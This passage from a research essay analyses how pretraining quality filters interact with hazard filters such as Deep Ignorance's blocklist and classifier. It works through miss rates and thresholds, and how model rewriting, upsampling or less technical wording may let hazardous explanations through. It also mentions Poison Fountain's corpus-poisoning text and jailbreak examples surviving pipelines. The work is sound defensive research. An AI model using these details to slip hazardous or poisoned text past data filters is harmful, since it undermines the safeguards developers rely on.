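Take a crawl of N pages, of which a share p is model-written. A filter keeps a fraction r_m of the model-written pages and a fraction r_h of the human-written ones. That leaves p·r_m·N model-written pages and (1 − p)·r_h·N human-written ones, so the new share is

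p′ = p·r_m / (p·r_m + (1 − p)·r_h)

The human-written share, 1 − p′, has the same denominator, with (1 − p)·r_h on top. Dividing one by the other gives a simpler rule:

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × (r_m / r_h)

The term on the left is the odds that a page in the filtered corpus is model-written. Filtering multiplies the odds by the enrichment factor, r_m / r_h. When the factor is 1, the model-written share stays the same no matter how many pages the filter removes. If a pipeline applies several filters in turn, their factors multiply, provided each is measured on the pages that reach that filter. If a corpus repeats its best pages, the average number of copies per page replaces the retention rate.

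No one seems to have published r_m and r_h for a real quality filter, so the two cases below are illustrations. Both use an r_h of 8.7%, the share of FineWeb's tokens that FineWeb-Edu kept (1.3 trillion of 15 trillion).

*Illustration 1: the filter favors model-written pages.* Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in Wikipedia style got another 6% of them past the FineWeb-Edu threshold. Adding 6 points to 8.7% gives an r_m of 14.7% and an enrichment factor of 1.69. If the model-written share is 24% before filtering, the odds rise from 0.32 to 0.53, and the share rises to about 35%.

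In Illustration 2, the filter disfavors model-written text. Suppose r_m is half of r_h, or 4.35% (an invented number). The odds then fall to 0.16 and the model-written share to about 14%.

The starting share matters about as much as the factor:

| Share before filtering | After, with a factor of 1.69 | After, with a factor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the Pew team's flags, English) | 16% | 5% |
| 24% (all pages) | 35% | 14% |
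| 33% (English only) | 45% | 20% |

These results depend on several assumptions, some of them weak. The 8.7% is a share of tokens, while p and the 6% are shares of pages. If the pages that pass are longer than average, then fewer than 8.7% of pages pass, and the same 6 points make a larger relative difference. For example, if 5% of pages passed (a made-up figure), r_m would be 11%, the factor would be 2.2, and the share in the first illustration would be 41% instead of 35%.

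The 8.7% also comes from a collection that already included some model-written pages, though its crawls end in early 2024 and most are much older. The 6% comes from complete rewrites in one style, but a model only edited some of the pages in the 24%, and those should gain less. The 6% also leaves out any pages that fell below the threshold after rewriting.

The 24% figure comes from a single recent crawl. Developers usually combine crawls from many years, and the older ones lower the share. A corpus that drew equally on pages from 2019 and from August 2026 would be around 12% model-written before filtering. Deduplication may raise the share, since it probably misses most paraphrases.

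The enrichment factor can in principle be far larger than 1.69, up to a limit set by the filter's strictness. A filter that keeps 5% of pages can make a rare kind of page at most 20 times as common. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French language models, describes a test in which questions from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school math problems, were hidden in a large web corpus and everything was ranked with the DCLM classifier. Every question ranked in the top 5%, so keeping only that slice would make such questions about 20 times as common in the training data. *Gaperon* suggests that the classifier favors short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning because its positive examples have that form. Benchmark questions are an extreme case, and ordinary model-written pages are unlikely to come near a factor of 20, though pages that resemble the classifier's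 chatbot examples could plausibly be enriched much more than average.

### The same page rewritten, and different pages

The first illustration assumes that the effect of rewriting a page equals the difference between model-written and human-written pages in general. The rewriting experiment kept each page's subject the same, but retention rates compare all model-written pages with all human-written ones, and people use models more for some subjects than for others. A model's style may raise the score of a chemistry tutorial, but a model-written page for a roofing company has little content that an educational filter would score highly, even if it is well written.

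There is decent evidence that much model-written text is commercial copy. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of machine-dominated sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of other sites. Many of the machine-dominated sites belonged to businesses such as plumbers, restoration services and behavioral health clinics, and few were personal or organizational sites. FineWeb-Edu's filter disfavors business pages, so it probably rejects most of this copy.

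Domains fit the same pattern. Pages on .edu and .gov, which would probably score well on an educational filter, contain the least model-written text. But they made up under 5% of the pages on the four domain types the Pew team compared in its early 2026 samples, which is too few to settle how filtering changes the overall share.

A page published to make money can still be educational. Someone who lives on advertising may publish thousands of explanations because people search for them. The researchers He and Govindan also sent Bing 10,000 how-to questions taken from article titles on the instructional site wikiHow. Of the sites returned with enough text to classify, 13.6% were machine-dominated, and 43.8% of the questions had at least one such site among the first ten results. In this sample, machine-dominated sites were about as likely as others to have a financial incentive. Models evidently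 write a good deal of instructional text as well as sales copy.

Both effects can operate at once, and then the total can be misleading. In this invented example, model-written pages pass more often within each kind of page, but most of them are commercial:

| | Human-written pages | Model-written pages |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are explanations | 30% | 10% |
| Explanations that pass the filter | 25% | 40% |
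| Share that are commercial | 70% | 90% |
| Commercial pages that pass | 2% | 3% |
| All pages that pass | 8.9% | 6.7% |

The enrichment factor is 6.7 / 8.9, or 0.75, so filtering lowers the overall share of model-written pages from 24% to about 19%. Among explanations, however, the model-written share rises from 9.5% to 14.4%. The filter favors model-written text on every subject, but a developer who looked only at the overall share would conclude that it works against such text.

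The reverse could also happen. If people mostly used models to write lessons, the overall model-written share would rise after filtering even if style had no effect on the classifier's scores. An enrichment factor for the whole crawl therefore can't show whether a classifier favors model-written prose. Nor can the rewriting experiment show how filtering changes the corpus. For technical explanations, the relevant enrichment factor is the one measured among those pages alone.

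### What developers have seen in their own data

The earliest evidence from a training corpus comes from FineWeb, developed by Hugging Face. In 2024 the company noticed that models trained on some recent crawls did unusually well, and wondered whether ChatGPT text was part of the reason. It had no reliable detector for such text, so it counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model", in each crawl. Their frequency stayed roughly constant until the spring 2023 crawl, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

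People use these phrases too, and most model-written pages contain none of them, so the count can show a trend but not the share of text that is model-written. Hugging Face concluded only that the new text did not seem to do drastic harm and might help in small training runs.

Phrase counts also go out of date. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 words and expressions typical of chatbots on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The rate rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2024, and was still 26 in early 2026. Over those last two years, the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 3.8% to 9.4%, and em dashes became twice as common. Newer models seem to use different phrases, so a filter or study that looks for "delve" will miss more of their text each year.

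Running a detector on pages in each band of quality scores, including those that fail, would show whether quality filters raise the model-written share. A search of recent papers found no study that reports this. The closest is *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026), which examines how training corpora change over time. They ran Desklib's open detector on FineWeb-Edu and on the parts of Nemotron-CC that a model had not rewritten. In both, the estimated probability that a text was machine-written was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. Four of Hugging Face's phrases showed the same pattern.

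Model-written text passes these filters in growing amounts. But Thomas and colleagues did not run the detector on the pages the filters rejected, so their results don't show what share of model-written pages the filters keep. Because the amount of model-written text on the web was also growing, the amount passing a filter would rise whether it kept 4% of model-written pages or 15%.

They also report that FineWeb-Edu's average educational score hardly changed over the years. This is weak evidence that newer pages, more of which are model-written, score no better, because the average could not have moved much in any case. FineWeb-Edu contains only pages that reached the score threshold, and most of those are probably close to it. If a tenth of them were model-written and scored 0.2 points higher than the rest (both numbers are invented), the average would rise by 0.02.

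Nemotron-CC's mix of quality tiers changed noticeably only in 2023 and 2024, the last two years of its data. The timing is consistent with an effect of model-written text, but changes in what Common Crawl collects can also alter a corpus. In 2017, for example, Common Crawl widened its list of addresses, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in Nemotron-CC.

Hugging Face's phrase counts come from text before educational filtering, and Thomas and colleagues' counts come from text after it. Comparing them could in principle show roughly how much filtering raises the share of pages that use these phrases. The published curves can't be used for this because one combines seven phrases and the other four, but anyone with both datasets could count the same phrases in each, crawl by crawl.

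## What happens to hazardous explanations when both filters act

A quality filter can give extra weight to a hazardous explanation only if the hazard filter misses it. The explanation's weight in training then depends on its quality score and on how often the pipeline repeats it. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but no one seems to have followed a set of hazardous explanations through the whole process.

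### How Deep Ignorance filters for hazards

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of a hazard filter. The researchers wanted to train language models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons but are otherwise as capable as before. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they used published research on dual-use biology, which has both beneficial and harmful applications. The makers of WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge, had collected about 24,000 such papers and 66,000 on general biology. The project counts a page as hazardous if it resembles the dual-use papers, even if it contains nothing like instructions for a weapon.

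The filter starts with a blocklist of 6,178 terms. To make it, the team had Llama 3.3 70B extract specialized terms from the dual-use papers and then check each one for relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if dual-use papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses. A page with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus without further checks. About 92% of pages pass this way, using almost no compute.

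Pages with two or more terms go to a classifier that the team built from ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that does not generate text. The classifier scores long pages in chunks, and the pipeline removes a page if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a page stays only if it looks almost certainly harmless. The hazard filter also covers the whole page, whereas FineWeb-Edu's quality classifier grades only the opening.

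Building the filter and running both stages on all the training data used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. About half of that went into generating synthetic data for the classifier. The main version of the filter, which applied the classifier only to the last part of the data, used 0.61%.

To measure the effect, the team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of DCLM web text and then on a final 50 billion tokens, half web text and half mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and instructions. The team then tested the models on WMDP-Bio questions in two formats. One presented all four options together, and the other had the models rate each option separately. Guessing gives 25% in both.

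| Filter in main stage, then final stage | Hazard questions, options shown | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist, blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages, both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, filtering roughly halved the unfiltered model's margin over chance. O'Brien and colleagues had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but they suspect that some of the remaining margin comes from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. General ability hardly changed. The blocklist alone lowered the score on MMLU, which includes some biology,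 by 1.7 points, and adding the classifier in the final stage recovered nearly all of that.

### How many hazardous pages get through

The blocklist missed about 2% of the hazardous documents in the team's tests. It also flagged many harmless ones. Only 58% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and that share fell to 44% when the team added ordinary web pages to the test.

That 2% was measured mostly on model-written text. Of the 10,809 hazardous documents in the test set, 2,444 were original papers and 7,338 were versions that Llama 3.1 8B had rewritten as lecture transcripts, exams or articles. The other 1,027 were web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labeled hazardous. The blocklist missed about 194 of the documents, judging by the published percentages. Even if all of those were rewrites, they would make up only 2.6% of the rewrites. Rewriting by a model therefore did little, if anything,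 to get documents past the blocklist. The rewrites all came from scientific papers, though, and probably kept much of their vocabulary, so the blocklist may catch them more easily than model-written web articles.

The web pages in the test don't help to estimate misses, because the team drew all of them from pages the blocklist had already flagged. Adding them therefore leaves the implied number of misses at about 194. The test did not search for hazardous pages among the 92% of web pages that the blocklist let through, so the miss rate on the web is unknown.

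The classifier can also let hazardous pages through, and the number depends on its threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5 in a version that used both stages throughout, the share of final-stage documents removed fell from about 5% to 2%. Some of the documents no longer removed must be harmless biology, but the removal rates alone don't show how many.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of detecting such text. The researchers had no labeled documents, so they generated all their test documents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless ones were its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were answers to WMDP questions from a version that does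 not refuse requests.

The best detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written description of what to flag, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, trained on labeled examples, reached 0.94. If the smaller model's precision and recall were equal, it missed about 6% of the harmful answers. Only the smaller model used little enough compute to scan the whole corpus.

Filtering with it lowered accuracy on WMDP's weapons questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the margin over chance, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. Adding the higher-scoring detector as a second step slightly raised accuracy on the weapons questions compared with no filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from their synthetic test documents. A filter's F1 score on model-written answers evidently predicts poorly how well it works on a web crawl.

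Two thirds of the margin over chance remained after filtering. Pages that the filtering missed could explain this, but so could harmless biology that helps a model work out the answers, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic has since warned that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

### Removing words instead of pages

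A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related knowledge such as biology.

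The difficult part was labeling individual tokens. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable subject. They found 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated any of these features. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels, and during language model training they either ignored the medical tokens when updating the model or replaced them with a placeholder.

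With the placeholder method, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect on larger models.

The token classifier was the better filter, although its F1 score (0.89) was lower than the document classifier's (0.94). The scores measure different tasks, and a document classifier can classify every page correctly and still leave medical sentences in pages about other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that a poor classifier can filter well if the developer lowers its threshold and accepts more wrongly removed text. They tested both classifiers on FineWeb-Edu pages, most of which predate chatbots, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers handle model-written text.

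This method is attractive for quality filtering because the pipeline can keep, and even repeat, a clear, highly rated page without its hazardous passages. Only the hazardous passages that the token classifier misses gain weight in the training data.

### The expected weight of a page

The expected number of times that a page appears in training is

weight = h × q × n

where h is the chance that the hazard filter misses the page, q is the chance that it then passes the quality filter, and n is the average number of copies of a page that passes both. The filters can run in either order, as long as the second chance describes the pages that got past the first. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, applied their hazard filter to DCLM pages that a quality classifier had already selected.

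Two separate advantages can raise q for a model-written technical explanation:

q_model / q_all = (q_human / q_all) × (q_model / q_human)

Here q_all is the retention rate of all pages, and q_human and q_model are the rates for human-written and model-written technical explanations. The first ratio is the advantage of human-written technical explanations over pages in general, and the second is the advantage of model-written explanations over human-written ones. The ratios multiply, so two modest advantages can produce a large one.

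There is good evidence for the genre advantage in at least one recent pipeline. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives token counts for each stage of filtering. After deduplication, 57% of the web text on science and related technical subjects survived the cleaning rules and the quality classifier, compared with 14% of other English web text. Less direct evidence comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained on FineWeb-Edu because models trained on ordinary FineWeb had done poorly on biomedical tests.

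Reflection AI gave technical pages their own filtering rules to protect them. It calculated that widely used cleaning rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text in its final corpus. In a pipeline with those rules, many technical explanations never reach the quality classifier, so the genre as a whole could make up a smaller share of the training data.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring both advantages together in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They studied Poison Fountain, a service that feeds web crawlers generated text, mostly technical documentation, that contains deliberate errors. DCLM's quality classifier rated 42.6% of this text above its threshold, 3.8 times the rate for English pages from a raw crawl (11.2%). FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the generated text a mean score of 1.21, barely above the 1.14 for FineWeb pages. The cleaning rules mattered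 here too, and only 0.1% of the generated text survived the whole DCLM pipeline. The generated text is mainly about software, and the comparison can't separate the effect of genre from that of machine authorship.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical, except for the overall retention rate of 8.7%, which was measured for FineWeb-Edu. Suppose a million crawl pages include 100 hazardous explanations written by people and 30 written by models. The hazard filter misses 5% of each group. The quality filter keeps 15% of the human-written explanations that reach it, 25% of the model-written ones and 8.7% of all pages.

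| | Human-written | Model-written | Total | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 100 | 30 | 130 | 23% |
| After the hazard filter | 5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 23% |
| After the quality filter | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.1 | 33% |

The quality filter keeps 87,000 of the million pages. This example ignores the harmless pages that the hazard filter also removes. The 1.1 hazardous explanations that remain amount to 13 per million kept pages, which is twice the 6.5 per million before quality filtering but only a tenth of the 130 per million in the crawl. The quality filter therefore undoes only a small part of the hazard filter's effect.

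Most of the doubling comes from the genre. If the quality filter kept 15% of the model-written explanations too, there would still be 11 hazardous explanations per million kept pages. Model authorship adds two more per million.

The number of model-written explanations in the crawl can matter more than either advantage. If the crawl had 300 of them instead of 30 and nothing else changed, the kept corpus would have 52 explanations per million, and models would have written 83% of them. Without any preference for model-written text, the corpus would still have 34 per million.

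### Count and concentration

In the example, quality filtering cuts the number of hazardous explanations from 6.5 to 1.1 but doubles their concentration in the remaining data. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the developer does with the space filtering frees.

The count is the number of distinct explanations from a given crawl that remain after filtering. Quality filtering nearly always lowers it, because a quality filter removes most pages of every kind. The count is the relevant measure for a developer who trains once on what remains of a single crawl, since the model will be trained on fewer hazardous pages than it would have been without quality filtering.

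Concentration matters more when the developer has decided in advance how much text to train on. To get a million pages without a quality filter, the developer needs a million pages that passed the hazard filter, and these include 6.5 hazardous explanations. With a quality filter, the developer needs 11.5 million pages that passed the hazard filter, and the million that remain include 13 hazardous explanations. If only the first million pages are available, the developer can repeat each kept page 11.5 times to reach the same total. Hazardous explanations then also appear 13 times, but only 1.1 of them are distinct.

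Upsampling leaves the number of distinct explanations alone and increases the number of appearances. Concentration rises only if hazardous explanations get more copies than the average kept page. The upsampling in Reflection AI's pipeline is fairly gentle. It keeps the best 45% of its general English web text and repeats it about 1.5 times on average, with a maximum of about two. Dolma 3 allows up to seven copies. The table continues the invented example with two made-up schedules:

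| Copies per page | Appearances | Per million page appearances | Model-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every page | 1.1 | 13 | 33% |
| Average page 1.5, human explanation 1.6, model explanation 1.8 | 1.9 | 14 | 36% |
| Average page 2, human explanation 3, model explanation 5 | 4.1 | 24 | 45% |

Developers can also repeat text from this genre more often than other text in training, before considering individual page scores. Reflection AI trained on its science and technical text 2.1 times on average, compared with 1.5 times for English web text. Some of the science and technical text comes from PDFs, so the 2.1 figure may not hold for web pages alone.

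Deep Ignorance used a less obvious kind of upsampling. To keep the amount of science in the final stage about the same, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the documents that the classifier removed with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. The added group included any hazardous documents that the classifier had wrongly cleared. The models still did about as badly on the hazard questions as those filtered with the blocklist alone, so the harm was probably small at such a low threshold. At a looser threshold, the same rule could bring back more of what the filter was meant to remove.

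Paraphrases may teach a model better than exact copies do. *It's All Training* cites earlier research in which rewritten web text helped models memorize facts better than word-for-word repetition did. If so, ten model-written versions of one explanation could have more effect than ten copies of a single page, even though both sets have the same total weight.

### Whether the two filters are independent

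The example assumes that a page's chance of getting past the hazard filter is unrelated to its quality. If the two are related, multiplying the average rates gives the wrong answer:

average of (h × q) = (average h) × (average q) + covariance of h and q

The covariance is positive if the hazard filter is more likely to miss pages that score well on quality. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of the hazardous explanations are clear and half are muddled. The quality filter keeps 25% of the clear ones and 5% of the muddled ones. The hazard filter's average miss rate is 5% in all three cases below.

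| | Misses, clear pages | Misses, muddled pages | Share passing both filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to clarity | 5% | 5% | 0.75% |
| Clear pages easier to catch | 2% | 8% | 0.45% |
| Clear pages harder to catch | 8% | 2% | 1.05% |

So the true figure could be 40% lower or higher than the simple estimate, even though both filters have the same average rates.

Clear explanations may be easier to catch because they normally name what they explain, and both the blocklist and the classifier depend on what a page names. Long, detailed pages also give the classifier more chunks to examine, and one high-scoring chunk is enough to remove a page.

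There are also reasons to expect the opposite. FineWeb-Edu's prompt disfavors highly technical writing, which a list of specialized terms catches most reliably. The hazardous pages that such a list misses may therefore be less technical than most and score somewhat better on educational quality. They may also be less dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues added the lectures, exams and articles to the training data because they worried that a classifier trained only on scientific papers would do poorly on other kinds of writing.

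This remedy may have taught the classifier to treat a model's writing style as a sign of hazard, because Llama's rewrites make up 68% of the hazardous training examples but only 14% of the harmless ones. If so, the classifier would catch more of the hazardous pages written by models, but it would also wrongly remove more of the harmless ones. This is an inference from the make-up of the training data, and checking it would require separate error rates for original and rewritten documents.

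In the first invented example, a small change in the hazard filter's miss rate would cancel the advantage of model-written explanations. If the filter missed 3% of them instead of 5%, their share after both filters would be 23%, the same as in the crawl. If it missed 10%, their share would be 50%. The difference in miss rates matters as much as the difference in quality retention, and researchers have measured it even less.

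### What safety and quality scores have in common

Because propella-1 labels documents for both quality and safety, its labels could in principle show how the two are related. *It's All Training* reports that, by these labels, SYNTH had the highest educational value of the corpora compared and tied with Wikipedia for the best possible safety ratings.

The ratings show that a corpus can score well on both measures, but they don't show how a hazardous explanation would score after a model rewrote it, because SYNTH's Wikipedia sources were already benign. They therefore don't establish that model-written pages are safe or that hazard filters tend to clear them. Among the other corpora, filtered web text did better than Wikipedia on reasoning and worse on safety, so a higher score on one measure doesn't guarantee a higher score on the other.

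In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues ran examples from a published attack, designed to make chat models comply with harmful requests, through three web pipelines. The examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for the clean versions. Pipelines built to select for quality don't seem to favor or remove harmful text much.

Subject matter can still affect quality scores in ways that developers don't want. Reflection AI tests its classifiers on a small set of difficult pages, including well-written documents on taboo subjects. On the whole set, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 0.52, DCLM's scored 0.65, and Reflection AI's own scored 0.91. A developer who corrects a classifier to judge the writing and not the subject gets a better quality filter, but then only the hazard filter is left to keep dangerous pages out.

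### What the remaining pages teach a model

The Deep Ignorance models trained mostly on DCLM pages, which had been through both kinds of filter. If quality filtering had concentrated the missed hazardous pages enough to matter, the models should have learned something from them. But they scored close to chance on the hazard questions when the answer options were hidden.

This is the best evidence that the combined effect can be small, though it has limits. DCLM dates from 2024 and contains much less model-written text than a current crawl would. The models are also small by current standards and were trained on 550 billion tokens, compared with 23.8 trillion for Reflection AI's Beam. Larger models might learn more from a few pages, although Rathi and Radford found that filtering had a greater effect as models grew.

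The team also tested how much hazardous text it takes to restore the missing knowledge. They trained the filtered models further on the dual-use papers, for 305 million tokens, and the models still failed to relearn much of the material. A handful of missed pages therefore seems unlikely to teach a model much. The comparison is imperfect because further training on a finished model differs from pretraining. The filtered models could also still use hazardous information well when a prompt contained it.

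An explanation can get a high quality score and still be wrong. DCLM's classifier passed Poison Fountain's text at a far higher rate than ordinary pages, but when Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of that text by hand, 70% of the documents had at least one factual or logical error. Some of the model-written hazardous explanations that pass both filters will probably be wrong too, and therefore less useful to an attacker.

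Wrong explanations can raise a model's score on hazard questions. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dual-use papers with false information and mixed the rewritten papers into the final stage of training, hoping to suppress the knowledge further. In many cases the filtered models did better on the hazard questions afterward. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the right answers without really knowing them.

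## How to measure the preference and reduce it

A corpus builder could measure the preference with existing tools. Researchers have separately tested most parts of the audit proposed below, but no one seems to have run all of it.

### Scoring matched versions of a page

The builder starts with pages from crawls before 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. Each page needs several versions with the same content: the original, an edit by a person, and rewrites by models from several companies. The editor and the models follow the same instructions, such as to make the page clear and keep every fact. The quality classifier then scores every version, and the gain from a model rewrite splits into two parts:

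rewrite − original = (human edit − original) + (rewrite − human edit)

A filter's preference for machine-edited text combines a reward for clearer presentation with whatever model authorship adds. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had no human edits for comparison, so nobody can divide the 0.30-point gain they found for FineWeb-Edu between the two. If human editors had raised the same pages' scores by 0.20 points (an invented figure), presentation would account for two thirds of the gain.

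Menus, footers and advertisements should stay the same in every version of a page. He, Govindan and colleagues kept them the same in the test sites for their detector by replacing only the main body of each page. For one set of sites, a model wrote the new body from a short description. For another, it polished the original text. Polishing is the better method to copy because writing from a description changes the facts. A budget of $300 paid for new bodies on 1,172 sites with about 15 pages each, or less than two cents a page.

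If a classifier scores only the first 512 tokens, the builder should match the lengths of the openings as well as the full texts, because a rewrite can move a definition into the opening. The builder should also score some later passages for comparison.

Rewriting also has side effects, such as a lost detail or an added sentence. *RATE* (2024), a method for finding which features of a chatbot's answer raise the score a grading model gives it, reduces these effects by rewriting twice. A model changes one feature of a text, such as its sentiment, and then changes it back. Comparing the two rewrites cancels many of the side effects, because both texts have them. To test a web filter, a model could turn a casual page into an encyclopedic one and back again. That would isolate the effect of style, but the human edits are still necessary to isolate the effect of authorship, because a model wrote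 both versions.

People who don't know the source should also grade the versions, using the filter's own prompt. With "gain" now meaning the rewrite's score minus the human edit's,

undeserved gain = classifier's gain − human graders' gain

Someone also has to check that the versions match. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), a paper on removing raters' biases, describes a workable procedure. Two experts examined 100 rewritten examples from each of two pipelines and judged whether the rewrite had added the intended feature and whether the better answer was still better. The experts agreed with each other about as often as with the pipelines, so some disagreement is probably unavoidable.

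The builder should also have the rater grade every version. If the rater scores human edits and model rewrites alike but the classifier doesn't, the preference probably comes from the embedding.

### Counting model-written pages in each score band

In the second part of the audit, the builder sorts pages from a real crawl into bands by quality score, including the bands the filter rejects, and runs an AI-text detector on a sample from each band. The builder then corrects each band's flagged share with the earlier formula, using the detector's sensitivity, s, and false-positive rate, q.

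Both error rates may differ between bands. To measure the false-positive rate q, the builder scores pages from before 2022 with the same quality classifier and runs the detector on each band. Visokay and colleagues measured q this way for other groupings and found sizable differences. On English-language pages, it ranged from 9.0% on moderately well-linked domains to 12.9% on the best-linked ones. The builder can measure s for each band using the model rewrites from the first part of the audit.

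Suppose the model-written share is 24% in the whole crawl and 30% among the pages that pass, an enrichment factor of 1.36. The builder draws n pages at random from each group and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a perfect detector,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.1824 + 0.2100) / 0.0036 ≈ 855

A real detector blurs the difference. If it catches 72% of model-written pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, it flags 20.7% of the first sample and 24.8% of the second. The six-point rise shrinks to about four points, and n roughly doubles:

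| Detector and rise | Pages needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| Perfect detector, 24% to 30% | 855 |
| Catches 72%, wrongly flags 4.5%, 24% to 30% | 1,675 |
| Catches 72%, wrongly flags 28.5% (as on pages mixing English with another language), 24% to 30% | 5,500 |
| Catches 72%, wrongly flags 4.5%, 6% to 7.5% | 12,600 |

These numbers hold only if the pages are independent. Pages from one site often share an author and a template, and Visokay and colleagues found that false flags cluster within domains. If each sample had five pages per site, with a correlation of 0.3 between pages from the same site (both figures are invented), the builder would need 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times as many pages, or about 3,700 instead of 1,675.

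A larger sample doesn't correct for wrong error rates. If the detector wrongly flagged 9.8% of the human-written pages that passed, but the builder assumed 4.5%, a machine-written share that stayed at 24% would appear to have risen to 30%. The same would happen if the detector caught 89% of the machine-written pages that passed, but the builder assumed 72%. Measuring the error rates within each band therefore matters more than adding pages. A better detector would also help. He, Govindan and colleagues estimate that a proprietary one costs over 300 times as much as their open one, which is too expensive for a whole crawl but probably not for a few thousand pages.

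### Technical pages and near misses

The builder then repeats both parts on benign technical pages, such as biology lessons and software tutorials, because the figure for the whole crawl mixes the effect of style with the effect of subject. This may take a much larger sample. If models wrote only 6% of these pages, the share on .edu sites, the last row of the table applies.

The other group to test is pages that barely passed the hazard filter. For a filter like the one in Deep Ignorance, these are pages with classifier scores slightly under the threshold, or with one blocklisted term where two would have triggered a check. An expert should first label a sample of these pages, and only the harmless ones should go to models for rewriting, because a clearer version of a hazardous page would be a new hazard.

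Every version should also go through the hazard filter. The results would show whether rewriting changes a page's chance of passing the filter, and whether the versions that pass tend to score well on quality. No one has measured this covariance. Harmless near misses are only stand-ins for hazardous pages, but they resemble them much more than recipes or news articles do.

Labeling also gives a rough upper limit on how many hazardous pages the filter missed. If an expert finds none in 1,000 randomly chosen near misses, probably fewer than 0.3% of all near misses are hazardous.

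### Remedies

| Remedy | What it could fix | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Inflated grades from the rater | Bias from the embedding | Researchers have used them to check raters |
| Prompts that reward substance | Points for polish | The rater's taste for familiar prose | In use, but not tested on this preference |
| Raters from several families | Self-preference | Biases that all raters share | In use for other reasons |
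| Adjusting scores for style | The reward for style | How much of that reward is deserved | Proposal |
| Topic-specific thresholds | Bias between subjects | Bias within a subject | In use for other reasons |
| Hazard review before repetition | Extra copies of missed hazardous pages | Pages that appear once | Proposal |
| Excluding detected model-written text | Most model-written pages | Text the detector misses, and all human-written hazards | Proposal |
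| Using only older crawls | Nearly all model-written pages | Missing recent knowledge, and all human-written hazards | Available now, but not tested on this preference |
| Dropping the quality filter | The whole preference | Everything else the filter kept out | Tested for model performance only |

No one seems to have measured the preference before and after applying any of these.

*Human labels.* Relabeling FineWeb-Edu's 460,000 sample pages by hand, at three minutes each, would take 23,000 hours. A builder could more realistically have people grade a few thousand pages and use those grades to correct the rater. But people also disagree with each other. In the human-graded set from *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025), the highest and lowest grades differed by at most one point on just over 60% of pages and by more than two points on about 14%.

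If people check only the pages a rater already likes, the builder shouldn't treat the unchecked pages as bad. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive--Unlabeled Learning* (2026) presents a method for such one-sided labels. The method brought raters' decisions closer to human preferences without retraining the rater, but the paper tested it on benchmarks for raters, not on web filters.

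Agreement with people may also be the wrong target. For *DataComp-LM*, 16 graduate students and professors labeled 499 pages as good or bad training material. Direct grading by a language model matched their labels best, ranking a good page above a bad one about 82% of the time, compared with about 73% for both the best and the worst fastText filter. But models trained on the pages it chose scored 28.5, while models trained on the choices of several fastText filters scored over 31. At Reflection AI, by contrast, the company's own classifier agreed best with quality judgments and also produced the best models. Training on data chosen by DCLM's classifier took 1.35 times as much computing power to reach the same result. That comparison covered only four classifiers, so a builder should still train a small model on relabeled data before adopting it.

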